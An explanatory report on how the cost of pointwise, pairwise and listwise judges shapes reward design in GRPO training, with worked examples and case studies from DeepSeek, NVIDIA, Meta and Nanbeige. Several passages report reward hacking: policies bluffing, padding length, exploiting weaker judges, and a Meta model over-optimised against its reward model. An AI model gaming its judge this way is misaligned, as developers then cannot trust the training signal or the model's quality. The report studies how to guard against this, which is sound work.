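# How the cost of judging shapes feedback in online reinforcement learning: single scores, paired comparisons and ranked lists

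## How does online reinforcement learning use judgments of single responses, pairs and lists?

Online reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, on responses written by its current version, whereas offline methods use responses written by an earlier version. In online training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, compared online and offline versions of a simple method that keeps correct solutions and trains on them. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the online version did clearly better later, once the policy had become less like the initial model. Online training can't use rewards collected in advance, because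 every step produces new responses.

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned largely from such rules. Essays and advice have no answer key, so another model has to judge them. This judging is a form of oversight because the verdicts decide which behaviour training reinforces. For example, the policy learns to bluff if the judge consistently rates confident bluffing above an honest "I don't know".

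### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the methods in this field. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect, and then checks whether a response did better or worse than the prediction. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. One step runs as follows:

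1. The policy writes n responses to each prompt in a batch. The number n is the group size.
2. The judge supplies a reward for every response.
3. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each response lies above or below its group's average.
4. The algorithm updates the policy. It makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule limits the incentive for large changes in a single update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy.

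*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step.

The third stage rests on one formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt asks why bread rises, and the policy writes four explanations, A to D. A judge reads each one alone and scores them 9, 4, 4 and 3 out of ten. The mean is 5, so the deviations are +4, −1, −1 and −2. Dividing the sum of their squares, 22, by the group size gives a variance of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.35. This is the convention stated in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026); dividing by n − 1 instead would shrink all four advantages by the same 13%. Each advantage is the deviation divided by the standard deviation, so explanation A's is 4/2.35, or +1.71.

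Now suppose the judge compares the same four explanations two at a time, making six comparisons. A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Each explanation's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37.

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
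| A | 9 | +1.71 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 4 | −0.43 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 4 | −0.43 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −0.85 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Both methods rank A best and D worst, but they change B's probability in opposite directions. With scores, the update makes B less probable because A's 9 raises the mean above the other three scores. With win rates, the update makes B more probable because B beat two of the three other responses. The comparisons also separated B from C, which had tied on scores, but they didn't record the size of A's lead. A would have had the same win rate if it were only slightly better than B. Which update is preferable depends on whether the gap between 9 and 4 reflects a real difference in quality.

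*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this win rate as one of several rewards for training a model to write long research answers. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the number of wins by a constant. The choice makes no difference with the formula above, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. The scale of the reward does matter in some variants of GRPO that skip this division.

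When rewards are win rates, six comparisons always produce six wins, so the group's average reward stays at 0.5 however good or bad the responses are. An algorithm that followed the exact gradient of the group's total reward would not change the policy. GRPO still updates it, because it credits each response with its own lead over the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that whenever rewards depend on the rest of the group, the expected update amounts to a zero-sum contest among the responses. Because the average win rate is constant, a developer cannot judge progress from the reward curve. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with their tournament rewards and used a separate evaluation to find out whether the policy had improved.

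### Single responses, pairs and lists

A pointwise judgment scores one response on its own. A pairwise judgment compares two responses and yields either a preference or a score for each relative to the other. A listwise judgment covers three or more responses at once and yields a ranking or a set of scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), mentions an example from machine translation in which a judge called GRRM scores a whole group of candidate translations jointly and GRPO trains on those relative scores.

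GRPO needs one number per response, whether the judge sees a single response, a pair or a list. Pointwise and listwise scores already have that form, but pairwise preferences must be converted. The most thorough method is a round robin, which compares every pair in a group of n responses. This takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or six for a group of four and 120 for a group of 16.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs of each format. A pairwise judge can pick up fine differences because it sees both responses, but turning its preferences into rewards often requires comparing every pair in the group. A listwise judge avoids those comparisons, but its score for a response can depend on the others in the list. The same explanation of bread might get a 7 among weak responses and a 5 among strong ones. A pointwise judge scores each response alone, so its scores can in principle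 carry over from one group to another. But its training data costs more to collect, because people can choose between two responses more easily than they can grade each on a scale.

### Training on pairs, scoring one at a time

Developers have a way around that drawback. A judge can learn from pairs and still score responses singly, and the standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their hidden quality scores:

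P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

If response a has a score of 2 and response b a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a is preferred. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. To train a reward model, a developer collects pairs with a known preference and adjusts the model until its scores make those preferences probable. The trained model scores each response separately, so a group of four takes four evaluations and no comparisons.

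This training determines only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Scores of −14.5 and −15.5 also imply a 73% chance that the first response is preferred. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses −14.5 as its example of a score that means nothing without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO suits such a judge well because subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary level. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages fit reward models trained on comparisons of responses to the same question.

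A judge can therefore be trained on one format and used with another, and the compute it needs to run depends on the format it is used with. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both kinds of training. Its safety model was trained on single responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs and has an output layer that returns a single preference score, although the paper's formula for the helpfulness reward lists two responses as inputs.

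Song and colleagues applied the idea to a judge that reads one response at a time and writes a critique followed by a score. During its training, the judge evaluates both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair several times. The Bradley–Terry formula determines the reward for each critique of the preferred response, which is larger the further the critique's score exceeds the rejected response's scores. After training, the judge scores each response once, without comparing it to another.

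Changing the format of judgments between training and use can also hurt results. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained two judges on the same preference data, one that returned a number and one that wrote out a preference. The second was much better at picking the better of two responses. They then scored each response by the probability that this second judge assigned to naming it the winner over a reference response, and most of the judge's lead disappeared in reinforcement learning. Part of their explanation is that these probabilities often collapse once the judge has written out its reasoning, so the scores carry little information about how close the comparison was.

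### Scalar and generative reward models

The judge that returned a number in that experiment is a scalar reward model. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single value. The resulting model produces a score in one pass through the network, without an explanation. A generative reward model can still generate text. It may work through a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names yeast" or "explains where the gas comes from", and often generates lengthy reasoning before a score or a preference.

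When a judge writes out its reasoning, its judgment is easier to inspect and can be more accurate. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 82.6% accuracy, while the best scalar model in its comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 78.8%. But the reasoning judge has to generate its text token by token, and it took 9.5 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.015 seconds for a small scalar model.

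This is why judging time became a consideration in choosing the format of judgment. A scalar model adds so little time to a training step that the number of scores hardly matters. When each judgment takes seconds, moving from 16 single scores to 120 comparisons multiplies an already long judging time, so a developer has reason to ask what benefit the extra comparisons bring.

### Resolution, calibration and robustness

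One possible benefit of comparing responses is better resolution, which is a judge's ability to separate responses of nearly equal quality. A judge that gives 7 out of 10 to both a good explanation and a slightly better one has too little resolution for that pair. In GRPO, low resolution directly weakens the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most of a group has the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero and the group contributes little to the update, however many of its responses were wrong. Yang and colleagues give weak separation as one of their reasons for abandoning single scores.

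Calibration is how well a judge's numbers match what they are meant to measure. If a judge's 8 means "publishable" for one prompt and "barely adequate" for another, its scores are poorly calibrated measures of quality. If it gives a response a 73% chance of winning, the response should win about 73 times in 100 such cases. Poor calibration does not always harm training. If a judge adds two points to every response to a given prompt, the group mean also rises by two, so the advantages stay the same. Poor calibration matters when a developer compares scores across prompts or checks whether the policy is improving. It also matters within a group if the judge exaggerates some gaps between responses and understates others, as the case of response B showed.

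Robustness is how well a judge's verdicts withstand irrelevant features and a policy trained to please it. A judge that favours long answers will teach the policy to pad its answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues name length and agreement with the user's beliefs as features that earn undeserved reward. When the policy exploits such weaknesses, it is called reward hacking. Concern about this led the developers of *DeepSeek-R1* to use preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage. When comparing pairs, a judge may also favour whichever response it reads first. When DeepSeek's developers prepared the pairs for their helpfulness model, they asked the judge about each pair four times, put the responses in random order and averaged the verdicts.

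Song and colleagues found that their pointwise judge came close to the leading pairwise judges on benchmarks of judging accuracy. When they used it to train policies, it produced better results than pairwise judges with substantially less computation.

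## What does judging cost in a training step?

The difference in computation between feedback formats depends on how often the judge runs and how much text it reads and writes each time. Reducing that computation does not necessarily shorten training, because the judge can run while the policy is still generating.

### Counting calls

For a group of n responses, a pointwise judge runs n times, a round robin takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, and a listwise judge runs once. In a training step with 128 prompts and 16 responses to each, scoring every response alone takes 2,048 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120 calls per prompt, or 15,360 in total. The ratio between the two is (n−1)/2, so it grows with the group, from 7.5 for 16 responses to 31.5 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Some pairwise methods need fewer calls. NVIDIA's ring of comparisons, for example, pairs each response only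 with its neighbours and needs n calls.

The number of calls doubles, to 30,720, if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In *Think Before You Score*, a paper on judging generated images, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to make the extra calls. They had three general-purpose vision-language models compare pairs of edited images, then compare them again in the reverse order. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, changed its preference on 25.5% of the pairs, and the two smaller ones, with 8 and 9 billion, changed theirs on 44.1% and 54.7%. On such pairs, the result of a single comparison depends more on the order or on chance than on the images.

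Single scoring can also take more than n calls. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each response against each rubric criterion separately, then give it an overall score. If each judgment takes its own call, seven criteria and an overall score require 128 calls for a group of 16 responses, more than the 120 in a round robin. To reduce computation, they turned off the judge's reasoning for criteria with low weights.

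### Counting tokens

Calls differ in length, so we now count tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Let P be the length of the prompt, including the judge's instructions; L the length of a response; and V the length of a verdict, including any reasoning.

| Format | Calls per group | Tokens read per group | Tokens written per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n | n(P + L) | nV |
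| Round robin | n(n−1)/2 | n(n−1)/2 × (P + 2L) | n(n−1)/2 × V |
| Round robin, both orders | n(n−1) | n(n−1)(P + 2L) | n(n−1)V |
| Listwise | 1 | P + nL | V |

In a round robin, each of the n responses appears in n−1 comparisons, and the judge processes it every time. With 16 responses and a short prompt, the judge processes about 15 times as much text as a pointwise judge, although it is called only 7.5 times as often.

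Now suppose that the 128 prompts have 200 tokens each and that every verdict has 1,000. The responses might be short answers of 800 tokens, or they might be transcripts of an agent's work, with all its tool calls and their results, of 20,000 tokens. The totals for the step, in millions of tokens, are as follows:

| Format | Read, short answers | Read, agent transcripts | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
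| Pointwise | 2.0 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Round robin | 27.6 | 617 | 15.4 |
| Round robin, both orders | 55.3 | 1,235 | 30.7 |
| Listwise | 1.7 | 41 | 0.1 to 2.0 |

The low figure for the listwise judge assumes that it writes 1,000 tokens for the whole list, and the high figure assumes 1,000 for each response. A listwise judge reads no more tokens in total than a pointwise judge, but it must read a whole group in a single call. For the agent transcripts, that means 320,200 tokens.

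A model processes the tokens it reads in parallel but writes tokens one after another, so a written token usually takes more time on the GPUs, the processors that run these models. Suppose it takes ten times as much. In a comparison of two short answers, reading then takes 1,800 units of GPU time and writing the verdict takes 10,000, or 85% of the total. In a comparison of two agent transcripts, reading takes 40,200 units, or 80% of the total. Shorter verdicts would therefore save a large share of the total in the first case but only a small share in the second.

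Caching can reduce how much text the judge has to process. If several comparisons begin with the same prompt and response, the software can process that opening once and reuse the result. It can't reuse its processing of the second response, because the model's internal representation of a text depends on what came before it. In a round robin of 16 responses, caching reduces the reading from 240 response lengths to 135 per group, still more than eight times the 16 that a pointwise judge reads.

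### Computation and delay

Waiting time depends on how many calls the judge can handle at once, as well as on the total number of calls. Suppose its GPUs can work on 512 verdicts in parallel and each verdict takes 9.5 seconds, the time *Think Twice* reported for its reasoning judge. The 2,048 single scores then take four rounds, or 38 seconds. The 15,360 comparisons take 30 rounds, or 285 seconds, and judging both orders takes 570 seconds. Doubling the number of GPUs would halve each delay but leave the total GPU hours unchanged.

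A developer can also hide the delay by judging finished responses while the policy writes others. Divide the prompts in a step into K batches, and let g be the time needed to generate one batch and j the time needed to judge it. Doing everything in sequence takes K(g + j). With separate GPUs for the judge, generation of the second batch overlaps with judging of the first, and so on. Only the first generation and the last judging have nothing to overlap with, so the total falls to g + j + (K−1) × max(g, j). Subtracting one from the other gives the saving:

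time saved = (K−1) × min(g, j)

With eight batches, 20 seconds of generation and 5 seconds of judging per batch, overlapping the two reduces the total from 200 seconds to 165. If judging takes 30 seconds per batch, overlap saves more, 140 seconds, but the total is still 260 because judging is now slower than generation and limits how quickly the batches finish.

The idealized formula assumes that all batches take equally long and that neither activity slows the other. In practice, responses vary greatly in length. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, a system for speeding up reinforcement learning, found that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one. While the policy finishes the few longest responses, a pointwise judge can score all the others. A comparison must wait for the slower of its two responses, and a listwise judgment must wait for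 the slowest in the group. In a round robin of 16 responses, 15 of the 120 comparisons must wait for the last response to finish.

Overlap also has to stop at the end of the step, because the advantages depend on the rewards of the whole group and the next step needs the updated policy. Some systems relax this limit by letting an older version of the policy keep generating, but Gao and colleagues warn that this often makes the trained model less accurate.

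### When generation dwarfs judging

A scalar reward model rarely delays a training step. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed a small one on a laptop GPU, using conversations that averaged about 220 tokens. The median time per response was 57 milliseconds in the default mode of the software library PyTorch and 19 milliseconds after compilation. Scoring 2,048 responses one after another would therefore take about two minutes in default mode or 39 seconds after compilation, on hardware far weaker than that used to train large models.

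Careless batching can waste much of that speed. Texts processed together must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with blank tokens. When Pulipaka and colleagues padded every text to one fixed length, their own scoring engine handled 10 responses per second in batches of eight. Grouping texts of similar length raised this to 54 per second, which would cut the time to score 2,048 responses from about 205 seconds to 38. They did not measure scoring within a full training step, so their timings don't show what fraction of a step this saves.

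Generative judges can also take a small share of the step's time. Gao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 H800 GPUs, using 128 prompts, eight responses to each and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the responses. Generating the responses took 71% of the time, updating the policy 22% and judging 7%.

A round robin over a group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, or 3.5 times as many calls. If each call took as long as before, judging would grow from 7% to 24.5% of the original step time, making the step 17.5% longer. Judging each pair in both orders would make it 42% longer. In both cases judging would still take less time than generation, so enough extra GPUs could in principle hide most of it. These estimates slightly understate the time comparisons would take, since each one reads two responses.

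*RollPacker* also reports that on coding tasks, the reward stage took nearly 22% of training time after the system had shortened generation. This stage ran the policy's programs against tests, with a limit of 30 seconds per test. It used no judge model, so the 22% doesn't measure time spent on judging.

Judging takes an even smaller share of the step when responses are long. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, profiles the training of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on 256 H100 GPUs, with groups of eight and outputs of 32,000 tokens. Generation took most of the step, followed by the policy update and then the rewards, which came from a mixture of rules, tests and a generative judge. Starting each reward calculation as soon as its response was complete cut the time spent in the reward stage by about 85%. But this raised the overall speed-up over the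 original system only from 1.16 to 1.17 times, because the reward stage was already short. Running generation at lower numerical precision then raised the speed-up to 1.52 times.

Besides running the judge, the reward stage has to convert the policy's output from token numbers back into text so that a reward model can score it. With large groups of long responses, this conversion alone could take 20% to 30% of the pipeline's total time. Spreading it over several processors accounted for the 1.16× speed-up.

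### When the judge holds up training

Weng and colleagues had a much slower judge. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses to each. The training setup had 16 H800 GPUs for the policy and another 16 for the judge, which checked the rubric criteria and gave the overall score. They timed the first 100 steps with rule-based rewards and then with two judges from the Qwen family of models:

| Reward and schedule | Generation and reward | Rest of step | Total | Overhead |
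|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | – |
| Qwen3.5 judge, in sequence | 156 s + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, overlapped | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 judge, overlapped | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% |

With the Qwen3.5 judge, judging took longer than generation. Overlapping the two could therefore save at most the 156 seconds of generation, and it saved 112. Even perfect overlap would have left 247 seconds of judging and a step about 29% longer than with rules. A faster judge or more GPUs could have removed that remainder, but better scheduling could not.

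The Qwen3 judge was faster and almost eliminated the delay, but it was less accurate. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge prefers better responses, the full reward scored 78.1 with the Qwen3 judge and 85.1 with the Qwen3.5 judge. Weng and colleagues used the slower, more accurate judge for their main training runs, though this kind of trade-off could push a developer towards weaker oversight. Size was not the main reason for the speed difference, since the models have 30 and 35 billion parameters and both use about 3 billion of them for each token.

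The overhead percentages measure delay and leave out the judge's hardware. The run with rules needed only the policy's 16 GPUs. If we count the judge's 16 GPUs for the whole step, the step with 7.7% overhead used about 2.2 times as much GPU time as the step with rules, and the step with 43.5% overhead used about 2.9 times as much. Several training runs shared the judge's GPUs, so the true figures depend on what else those GPUs were doing.

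The rubrics also had to be written before training, and GPT-5 wrote those used in the main runs. When Weng and colleagues tried an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters instead, it took about six hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts. At that rate, their 12,972 training prompts would need about 670 GPU hours, roughly the same as the 672 they used to train their 7-billion-parameter policy, not counting its judge. But each rubric can be reused for every response to its prompt and in every later run, so the compute per judgment falls with use.

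Reserving GPUs for a judge lets judging overlap with other work but can leave those GPUs idle. In *RollPacker*, a GPU reserved for the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged only about 22.6% utilisation because responses arrived a few at a time and the judge worked in small batches. Gao and colleagues note that systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs for judging, for example a quarter. *RollPacker* instead runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy, keeping most of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and loading them when needed.

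If the total number of GPUs is fixed, reserving some for the judge can slow training down. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained video generators with vision-language judges that reasoned at length about each video. They had six GPUs and generated 12 videos per step. When all six worked on generation, judging and the policy update in turn, judging and the update together took 63% to 75% of the step. When two GPUs only judged and the other four did the rest, training ran at 71% to 78% of the speed with all six sharing the work. The judge's GPUs were idle for 64% of each step, mostly during the policy update, and the other four spent 13% of the step waiting for the last scores.

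This result is compatible with the gains Weng and colleagues reported, because their judge kept its own 16 GPUs in both the sequential and the overlapped runs, so overlap took no GPUs from the policy. Peng and colleagues had to take the judge's two GPUs from the other work. To compensate, they began the policy update before the rewards arrived. The advantage enters the update only as a multiplier, so the system can do most of the calculation in advance and multiply later. Clipping depends on the advantage's sign, so the system prepares a version for each case. With further changes, including moving some of the update onto the judge's idle GPUs, training ran 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as when the six GPUs did everything in turn.

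### Estimating the balance in advance

A developer can roughly forecast how long judging will take relative to generation from the number of tokens each model writes. For n responses of L tokens each and verdicts of V tokens each, the policy writes nL tokens, a pointwise judge writes nV, and a judge that compares every pair in a round robin writes n(n−1)V/2. If the judge and the policy write at the same speed, pointwise judging takes longer than generation when V exceeds L. A round robin takes longer than generation when V exceeds 2L/(n−1), which is much less than L when the group is large.

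For 16 responses of 800 tokens, that threshold is 107 tokens. Almost any verdict with written reasoning is longer, so a round robin would take more time than generation unless the judge were faster or had more GPUs. For 16 responses of 16,000 tokens, the threshold is about 2,100 tokens, which is enough for substantial reasoning.

The forecast leaves out the judge's reading, which matters most for long responses. In a round robin of 16 without caching, the judge reads each response 15 times. Agent transcripts widen the gap between what the judge reads and what the policy writes, because much of a transcript may be search results or program output. When the policy writes long reasoning answers, a pointwise judge has plenty of time to score them without noticeably delaying the training step. But a round robin over long agent transcripts can take a lot of compute even if its verdicts are only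 a few words long.

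## Which formats have developers chosen, and did cost decide it?

NVIDIA, Meta and the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin have each described training a language model against a learned judge, and they chose different formats. NVIDIA's judge compares only a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses. Meta's judge scores each response alone during training. Boss Zhipin's laboratory used single scores first and comparisons afterwards. Only NVIDIA named cost as a reason, and cost better explains why it limited the number of comparisons than why it chose to use them.

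### NVIDIA's ring of comparisons

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the training of a model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token. After training the model on tasks with checkable answers, NVIDIA trained it further on chat prompts, with rewards from a generative judge. Each step used 128 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt.

NVIDIA rejected a round robin, which would take 120 comparisons per prompt, because comparing every pair becomes "prohibitively expensive" for large groups. It arranged the 16 responses in a ring, and the judge compares each one only with its two neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, the recipe it published for other developers, uses the same ring.

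Each response appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, which NVIDIA intended to correct position bias. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first, every response gets that half point once, and the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. But the judge compares each pair in only one order, so a bias that varies from pair to pair, such as one that is stronger when the two responses are close in quality, does not cancel.

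The judge first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses. It then writes a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each, and a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking score affects the reward only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. In that case, NVIDIA adjusts them as follows:

first score + (3.5 − ranking score)

second score + (ranking score − 3.5)

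Two responses that tie at 4 with a ranking score of 3 therefore end up with 4.5 and 3.5. The reward for a response is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. With the four explanations of why bread rises, a ring might produce these results:

| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Scores after tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 and 3 | not used | 5 and 3 |
| B and C | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
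| C and D | 3 and 2 | not used | 3 and 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 5 | not used | 2 and 5 |

The rewards are 5 for A, 3.25 for B, 2.75 for C and 2 for D. The judge never compared A with C or B with D, but the helpfulness scale makes their rewards comparable. If the judge had reported only winners, B and C would have had one win each and the same reward, even though the judge preferred B when comparing the two directly. In a ring of any size, a response can win only zero, one or two comparisons, so separating the responses depends largely on the scores.

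During training, NVIDIA penalized its judge for each point of error in its two helpfulness scores and in its ranking score. The judge also saw each training pair in both orders. This format is a hybrid of single scores and paired comparisons, because the judge sees two responses but scores each one on an absolute scale.

The tie-break can separate the rewards of two responses with equal helpfulness scores more than those of two responses with different scores. A pair with scores of 4 and 3 ends up one point apart, while a pair that ties at 4 with a ranking score of 2 ends up three points apart. This would matter little if the judge rarely combined equal scores with a strong preference, but NVIDIA does not report how often that happened.

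In its account of this stage, NVIDIA reports no experiment comparing the ring with all pairs or with single scores. It also does not discuss any number of comparisons between the ring's 16 and the 120 needed for all pairs, although comparing a response with only two arbitrary neighbours gives a noisy estimate of where it ranks in its group.

### Longer reasoning and its correction

When NVIDIA trained with these rewards alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, but the judge saw only the final answers, so NVIDIA did not regard the growth as reward hacking. The policy was using more computation to write answers that the judge preferred, as models also do when they learn mathematics. But chat prompts seldom need much reasoning, so NVIDIA wanted to remove the excess.

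Its correction gives the response with the shortest reasoning in each group a weight of 1, the one with the longest a weight of 0, and the others weights in between. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. For three responses with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the rewards change by +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. A second term does the same for the length of the final answer.

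NVIDIA also added a brevity bonus for high-scoring responses. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 points if its original reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the same rule applies to the response with the shortest answer. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

These additions are large relative to the judge's scores. The helpfulness scale spans only four points, and a highly rated response that is the shortest on both counts can gain two points on one that is the longest on both. The additions also have little to do with the ring, because a judge that scored final answers one at a time would equally reward any extra reasoning that improved those answers.

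### What changed in Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA kept using paired comparisons to train two larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes its approach as similar to Nano's. NVIDIA again built the judge from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, but this time trained it to follow written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's own identity. For Nano, NVIDIA used the judge only in the chat stage. For Super, it used the judge throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences.

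NVIDIA switched to a much larger judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the judge, particularly when the judge was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reasoned before scoring reduced the problem but left substantial failures. NVIDIA therefore built the new judge from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra itself and trained it on more data. The judge still reads two responses and produces two scores and a ranking score. If there are several principles, it does this for each one and then gives overall scores, and only the overall scores are used as the reward.

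Neither technical report restates how NVIDIA pairs the responses, so it is uncertain whether the ring survived. NVIDIA's setup guides do show how much hardware it set aside. NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* lists the configuration for Super's final stage, and the guide to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives one for the model that learns from the pairwise judge alone. In both, the judge runs on nodes, or servers, that belong to NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for running tasks and computing rewards:

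| Run | All nodes | Nodes for generation | Nodes for NeMo Gym | NeMo Gym's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super, final stage | 72 | 32 | 8 | 11% |
| Ultra, chat model | 80 | 28 | 20 | 25% |

Super's nodes have eight GPUs each and Ultra's have four, so the pools contain 64 and 80 GPUs. Super's configuration lists eight parallel copies of the judge, which would be consistent with one copy per node. Ultra's 20 nodes may be more than its judge needs, because NVIDIA used the same layout for an instruction-following model that also required other judges. In the guide's example for Ultra's main training stage, which mixes chat with many other tasks, 16 of 260 nodes (about 6%) run the pairwise judge.

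These figures allow a rough check on the claim that comparing all pairs would take too much compute. Suppose that Super used the ring and that its judge kept all eight nodes busy. Comparing all pairs at the same speed would take 60 judge nodes instead of eight, raising the total from 72 to 124. Under the same assumptions, the total for Ultra's chat model would rise from 80 to 210. Such a run is possible, but NVIDIA would need a large benefit from the extra comparisons to justify it.

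For Ultra, NVIDIA also uses the pairwise judge only to train the chat teacher, one of more than ten specialised teacher models. In a later stage, the final model writes one response per prompt, and the relevant teacher computes the probability of each token. These probabilities give the final model a training signal for every token, without groups of responses or further pairwise judgments.

### Meta's single scores

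*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. It trained 15 successive versions, starting from its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

Meta built a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge from that same model and trained both on human preferences between responses. Neither writes out any reasoning.

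Nie and colleagues tested both judges on pairs about which three annotators had agreed. The pairwise judge was slightly more accurate, choosing the preferred response in 72.1% to 72.9% of cases, depending on its training data, compared with 70.6% to 71.0% for the pointwise judge. Before training on preferences, the two had been almost level at 67.1% and 66.8%. Meta still used the pointwise scores for reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues do not explain why. They also did not train a policy against each judge, so it is unknown whether the extra accuracy would have produced a better chatbot.

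Either cost or convenience could explain the choice. Meta used its scores for several purposes besides reinforcement learning. To prepare data for an earlier training stage, it generated several responses to a prompt and kept the best one if its score exceeded a threshold. It also selected prompts by how widely the scores of their responses varied. Both tasks would take extra steps with a judge that only picks the better of two responses. Meta's change of algorithm also suggests that convenience mattered. It began with a method that learns from preferred and rejected responses and later switched to GRPO, which increased the number of engaged users by 1.52% relative to the older method in a live test. Nie and colleagues think this was because GRPO can learn from the scores of all the responses.

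Those scores were poorly calibrated across prompts. Meta first tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores, but the averages often reflected style or conversation length. Longer conversations scored systematically lower, so role-playing and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. Meta therefore switched to the variation in scores within each prompt, which, like GRPO's advantages, does not depend on their absolute level.

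Meta did use the pairwise judge to evaluate finished models. It calculated how often a new version's response beat the old version's, once with each judge, to reduce the risk of choosing a model that had merely learned to score well with one of them. This evaluation needs few comparisons because two versions produce one pair per prompt, so 10,000 prompts need 10,000 comparisons.

The twelfth version showed why such checks were necessary. Its responses beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, according to Meta's reward models, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, the number of engaged users barely changed and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had optimised the policy too far against its reward model, and afterwards tried to keep these win rates below 65%. The warning came from the gap between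 the two sources of prompts. Nie and colleagues do not report whether the pointwise and pairwise judges disagreed about this version, so the episode doesn't show that the pairwise judge caught a problem the pointwise judge had missed.

### From single scores to comparisons

*Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Boss Zhipin's Nanbeige LLM Lab, which used both formats in training, one after the other. After supervised training, the model still repeated itself and reasoned for too long. The lab found that a pointwise judge trained on human preferences gave such responses low scores, so it ran GRPO with that judge on groups of eight responses. On a coding benchmark, the share of responses cut off for being too long fell from 5.27% to 0.38%.

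The laboratory then switched to a pairwise judge because, it said, a shortage of high-quality preference data limited how much further the pointwise stage could improve the model. As another source of data, it used pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model. It filtered these pairs with checklists to make sure the labels were reliable, then trained the new judge on them.

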